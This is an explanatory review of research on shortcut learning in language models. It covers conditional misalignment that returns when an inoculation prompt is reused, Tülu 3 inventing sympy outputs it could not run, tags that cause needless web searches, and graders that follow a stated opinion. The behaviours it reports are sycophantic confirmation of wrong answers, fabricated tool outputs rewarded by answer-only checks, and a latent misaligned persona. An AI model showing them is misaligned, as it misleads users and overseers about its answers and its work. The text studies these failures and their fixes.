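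A model can also keep the unwanted habit and show it when the instruction returns. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models whose training data led them to identify as Hitler. After training with one inoculation prompt, no model did so without a system prompt, but the rate was 90% when the inoculation prompt was used again, and some paraphrases of it also had a substantial effect. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), where the instruction used an invented token, even a negated version of the instruction often brought the bad behavior back. The GCD results are consistent with this. When Wichers and colleagues told the GCD models at test time to behave as if the user were right, inoculation made no significant difference to their sycophancy. A user who insists that a wrong answer is right might have a similar effect.

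*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) tries to narrow the set of prompts that bring back the unwanted trait. It uses the inoculation prompt only on examples that show the trait. The other examples get neutral prompts, unrelated statements, requests for the opposite behavior, or an instruction not to follow the inoculation prompt.

### LaTeX and invented tool outputs

Prompt patterns also get into training data by accident. One math dataset, NuminaMath, makes up 6.8% of Tülu 3's SFT data. Murray and colleagues found LaTeX, a typesetting code for formulas, in 23% of its prompts but only 0.07% of prompts in the other math datasets. Of NuminaMath's responses, 65% use sympy, a Python library for algebra. A model trained on this mixture could therefore learn to use sympy whenever a prompt contains LaTeX.

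Writing a program is often a good way to solve a math problem, but Tülu 3 had no way to run one, so it could write the code and then make up the output.

To test the association, Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to questions from another math dataset without changing their meaning. For example, they put dollar signs around the numbers in a question about a sequence that begins 1,000,000; 500,000; 250,000. Tülu 3's use of sympy rose by 50%, and its accuracy fell because the invented outputs were often wrong.

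The LaTeX made the model choose a method it could not carry out, but did not suggest any particular answer. An irrelevant word might similarly push a model from arithmetic toward algebra.

The added code could also have made the questions harder to read, but a similar experiment with a comparison model makes this less likely to be the whole explanation. Murray and colleagues restyled 1,500 logic questions to look like the data extraction tasks in Tülu 3's training data, with phrases such as "You will be shown". Tülu 3 wrote 70% fewer tokens on average, often answering with a single word, and its accuracy fell by 14%. The restyling barely affected Qwen2-7B, which had not been trained on that data.

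The sympy habit survived Tülu 3's later training with DPO and reinforcement learning. Murray and colleagues also followed three other habits through these stages, including a tendency to give short answers in Malay and Indonesian. Each stage sometimes strengthened a habit and sometimes weakened it, and they could not predict which. Checking final answers may do little to prevent invented outputs, because a made-up output that happens to be right earns the full reward.

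Small changes in wording can affect stronger models just as much. Murray and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 2 + 5 = 7, using dozens of wordings, 20 times each. The model said the sum was wrong every time when asked "Is it correct that 2+5=7?" but never when asked "Is it true that 2+5=7?"

### Tags that trigger web searches

*Spurious Tool Use* added cues to the factual half of the training questions, where a web search helps, and left the math half unchanged. The three cues were the tag "WEB_INDEX_742", the tag "REFERENCE", and an instruction to put the final answer between special tags, a format common in systems that search for information. After reinforcement learning, the researchers added the same cues to GSM8K problems, where searching is useless.

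| Cue | Searches with cue | Searches without | Accuracy with cue | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "WEB_INDEX_742" | 40.1% | 0.9% | 83.0% | 84.4% |
| "REFERENCE" | 21.3% | 1.2% | 86.4% | 89.2% |
| Answer between tags | 9.5% | 0.0% | 81.6% | 93.4% |

The first tag raised needless searches by 39.2 points, while accuracy differed by only 1.4 points. If the test had 500 problems, as the scores suggest, that difference is 7 problems, which could easily be chance. The model could search, ignore what it found and still solve the problem, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have missed the needless searches.

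The instruction about answer tags produced the fewest searches and the largest loss of accuracy, 11.8 points. The loss is bigger than the rise in searches, so the instruction probably changed more than the model's use of search. The model may also have treated the problem like a factual question and calculated less carefully. The instruction lowered the original model's accuracy by only 1 point, so the format is not hard to follow.

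Comparing separate runs is less reliable because accuracy on problems without a cue ranged from 84.4% to 93.4% across the three trained models. Comparing results within each model avoids most of this problem, since the same model answers both versions.

The researchers also tried the reverse, adding cues associated with programming, such as a Python notebook header, to the math half of the training data and then to factual questions in the test. The cues caused little extra use of Python. During training, accuracy on factual questions had risen from about 45% to 75%, while accuracy on the math problems stayed between 45% and 50%. The researchers conclude that a model associates a cue with a tool only when it has learned to use that tool well. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever precedes a reward, so a model that starts earning rewards by searching may also learn to search when it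 sees the tag.

The meaning of the cue mattered too. When the researchers put programming cues on the factual questions, the model learned the task, but adding those cues to math problems raised its rate of needless searches by at most 3.5 points. When they put the search cues on the math questions, the model formed no clear habit. These results support the researchers' account, but they compared only two tasks, which differ in more than how quickly the model learned them.

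The researchers also varied what share of the training examples containing the instruction about answer tags were factual questions. On GSM8K, the instruction raised searches by 8.4 to 9.5 points when that share was at least 80%, and by less than 1 point when it was 70% or below. This looks like a threshold, unlike the gradual change in how often Tülu 3 wrote "I hope it is correct". The threshold's exact position is uncertain because each level was run only once.

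An extra reward removed the habit. The ordinary reward depends only on the final answer, so a needless search costs nothing. In the new version, GPT-5 Nano judges whether a competent model could have solved the problem without each tool call, and every needless call costs 0.5:

reward = (1 if correct, otherwise 0) - 0.5 × needless calls

Under the "tool-necessity reward", a correct answer earns 0.5 with one needless search and 0 with two, the same as a wrong answer with no searches. With this reward, the tags raised searches on math problems by at most 0.3 points, and GSM8K accuracy was between 88.8% and 92.8% with or without a cue. Because a model that never searches does fine on math, these results don't show whether the model still searched when it needed to. The method also depends on a separate action that a judge can assess, which a preference for small numbers doesn't involve.

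### A sentence that predicts the grade

In the last experiment, models graded solutions rather than writing them. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, gave models a competition math problem with a solution and asked them whether the solution was correct. Each prompt ended with "I think this solution is correct", "I think this solution is incorrect", or a statement that the writer was unsure.

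In the training data, 95% of the incorrect solutions came with the opinion "incorrect", compared with 5% of the correct ones. The remaining solutions were split equally between the other two opinions. Matton and colleagues fine-tuned six open models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters and tested them on 2,600 solutions with the association reversed, so that 95% of the correct solutions came with "incorrect".

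A model that ignored the math and followed the opinion would get 5% of these right. The fine-tuned models got 5.9% right on average when trained to predict the whole text, and 6.4% when trained to predict only the grade. They were relying almost entirely on the final sentence.

The researchers also measured AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random correct solution above a random incorrect one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. The models trained on the whole text scored 0.961 when the opinions matched the training data and 0.062 when they were reversed.

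The models already relied on this shortcut before fine-tuning, with an AUROC of 0.948 when opinions matched and 0.113 when they were reversed. Training on data in which the opinion predicted nothing largely removed this reliance, raising the AUROC with reversed opinions to about 0.7 or 0.8, depending on the training method.

### Correcting the grade at test time

Matton and colleagues corrected the grades without retraining the model. Their method, counterfactual test-time augmentation, makes a copy of the prompt with each of the three possible opinions, has the model grade every copy, and averages the grades. The original opinion no longer affects the result, because every solution is graded with the same three opinions.

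How well this works depends on the weights in the average. In the paper's simplified theory, an opinion *s* adds a fixed amount to the log-odds that the solution is correct:

λ(*s*) = log(*P*(*s* | correct) / *P*(*s* | incorrect))

This is log(0.05/0.95) = -2.94 for "incorrect" and log(0.475/0.025) = +2.94 for each of the other two opinions. The next table applies the formula to two invented solutions, one with a 30% chance of being correct based on its content and the other with a 70% chance.

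| Grade from the model | 30% solution | 70% solution |
|---|---|---|
| With "incorrect" | 2% | 11% |
| With "correct" or "unsure" | 89% | 98% |
| Equal average of the three | 60% | 69% |
| Ideal weighted average | 30% | 70% |

The equal average ranks the two solutions correctly but rates both above 50%, because two of the three opinions raise the grade. The experiment had the same problem. In the models trained on the whole text, equal weights recovered the ranking, raising AUROC from 0.062 to 0.700, but accuracy reached only 51.9% because the usual cutoff of 50% was wrong for the new scores.

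The ideal weight for each opinion is its probability given the content of the solution. For the 30% solution, "incorrect" gets a weight of 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.68. Matton and colleagues estimate these weights from the probability the model assigns to each complete prompt. This worked fairly well for models trained on the whole text, with an AUROC of 0.745 and an accuracy of 61.9%. It worked less well for models trained only on the grade, which had not learned how opinions and solutions correlate. Researchers can choose between the two kinds of average using a set of checks that needs no correct grades.

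Test-time correction recovers only what the model has learned. Among the models trained only on the grade, correcting with equal weights gave an AUROC of 0.676, while training on balanced data gave 0.791. The shortcut therefore overrode an ability that the models still had, and it probably also kept them from learning to grade better, because the opinion already predicted most of the training labels.

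The method also requires a known cue that someone can edit without changing the correct answer. A separate sentence at the end of a prompt is easy to edit this way. The instruction to divide by 20 in the baseball card problem doesn't meet this requirement, because removing it changes the answer from 1 to 20.

### Displacement or an added habit

The GCD and grading experiments give the best evidence of displacement, because the researchers measured what the models could do without the misleading cue. Gemma confirmed wrong answers to questions it could answer correctly, and the graders ranked solutions much better once the opinions no longer influenced them. The LaTeX result probably shows displacement too, because accuracy fell even though the questions' meaning hadn't changed. Unless the formatting itself caused the errors, the invented outputs must have replaced some solutions that would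 have worked.

The "WEB_INDEX_742" tag led to many needless searches, but the model usually solved the problem as well as it did without the tag. The instruction about answer tags seems to have made the model fail some problems it would otherwise have solved, although the searches alone can't explain how.

In each experiment, the cue influenced a choice among very few options: confirming an answer or correcting it, using sympy or writing out the steps, searching or not, and grading a solution as correct or incorrect. None of the cues had to supply the answer to a new calculation, so these results fit the earlier argument that a simple cue can determine a label or a method more easily than a number. They give little reason to expect that a restricted answer range would make a capable model guess.

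A cue in the prompt is also easier to test than a pattern in the answers, because researchers can add or remove it without changing the problem or training a second model. But they can only test for cues they already suspect.
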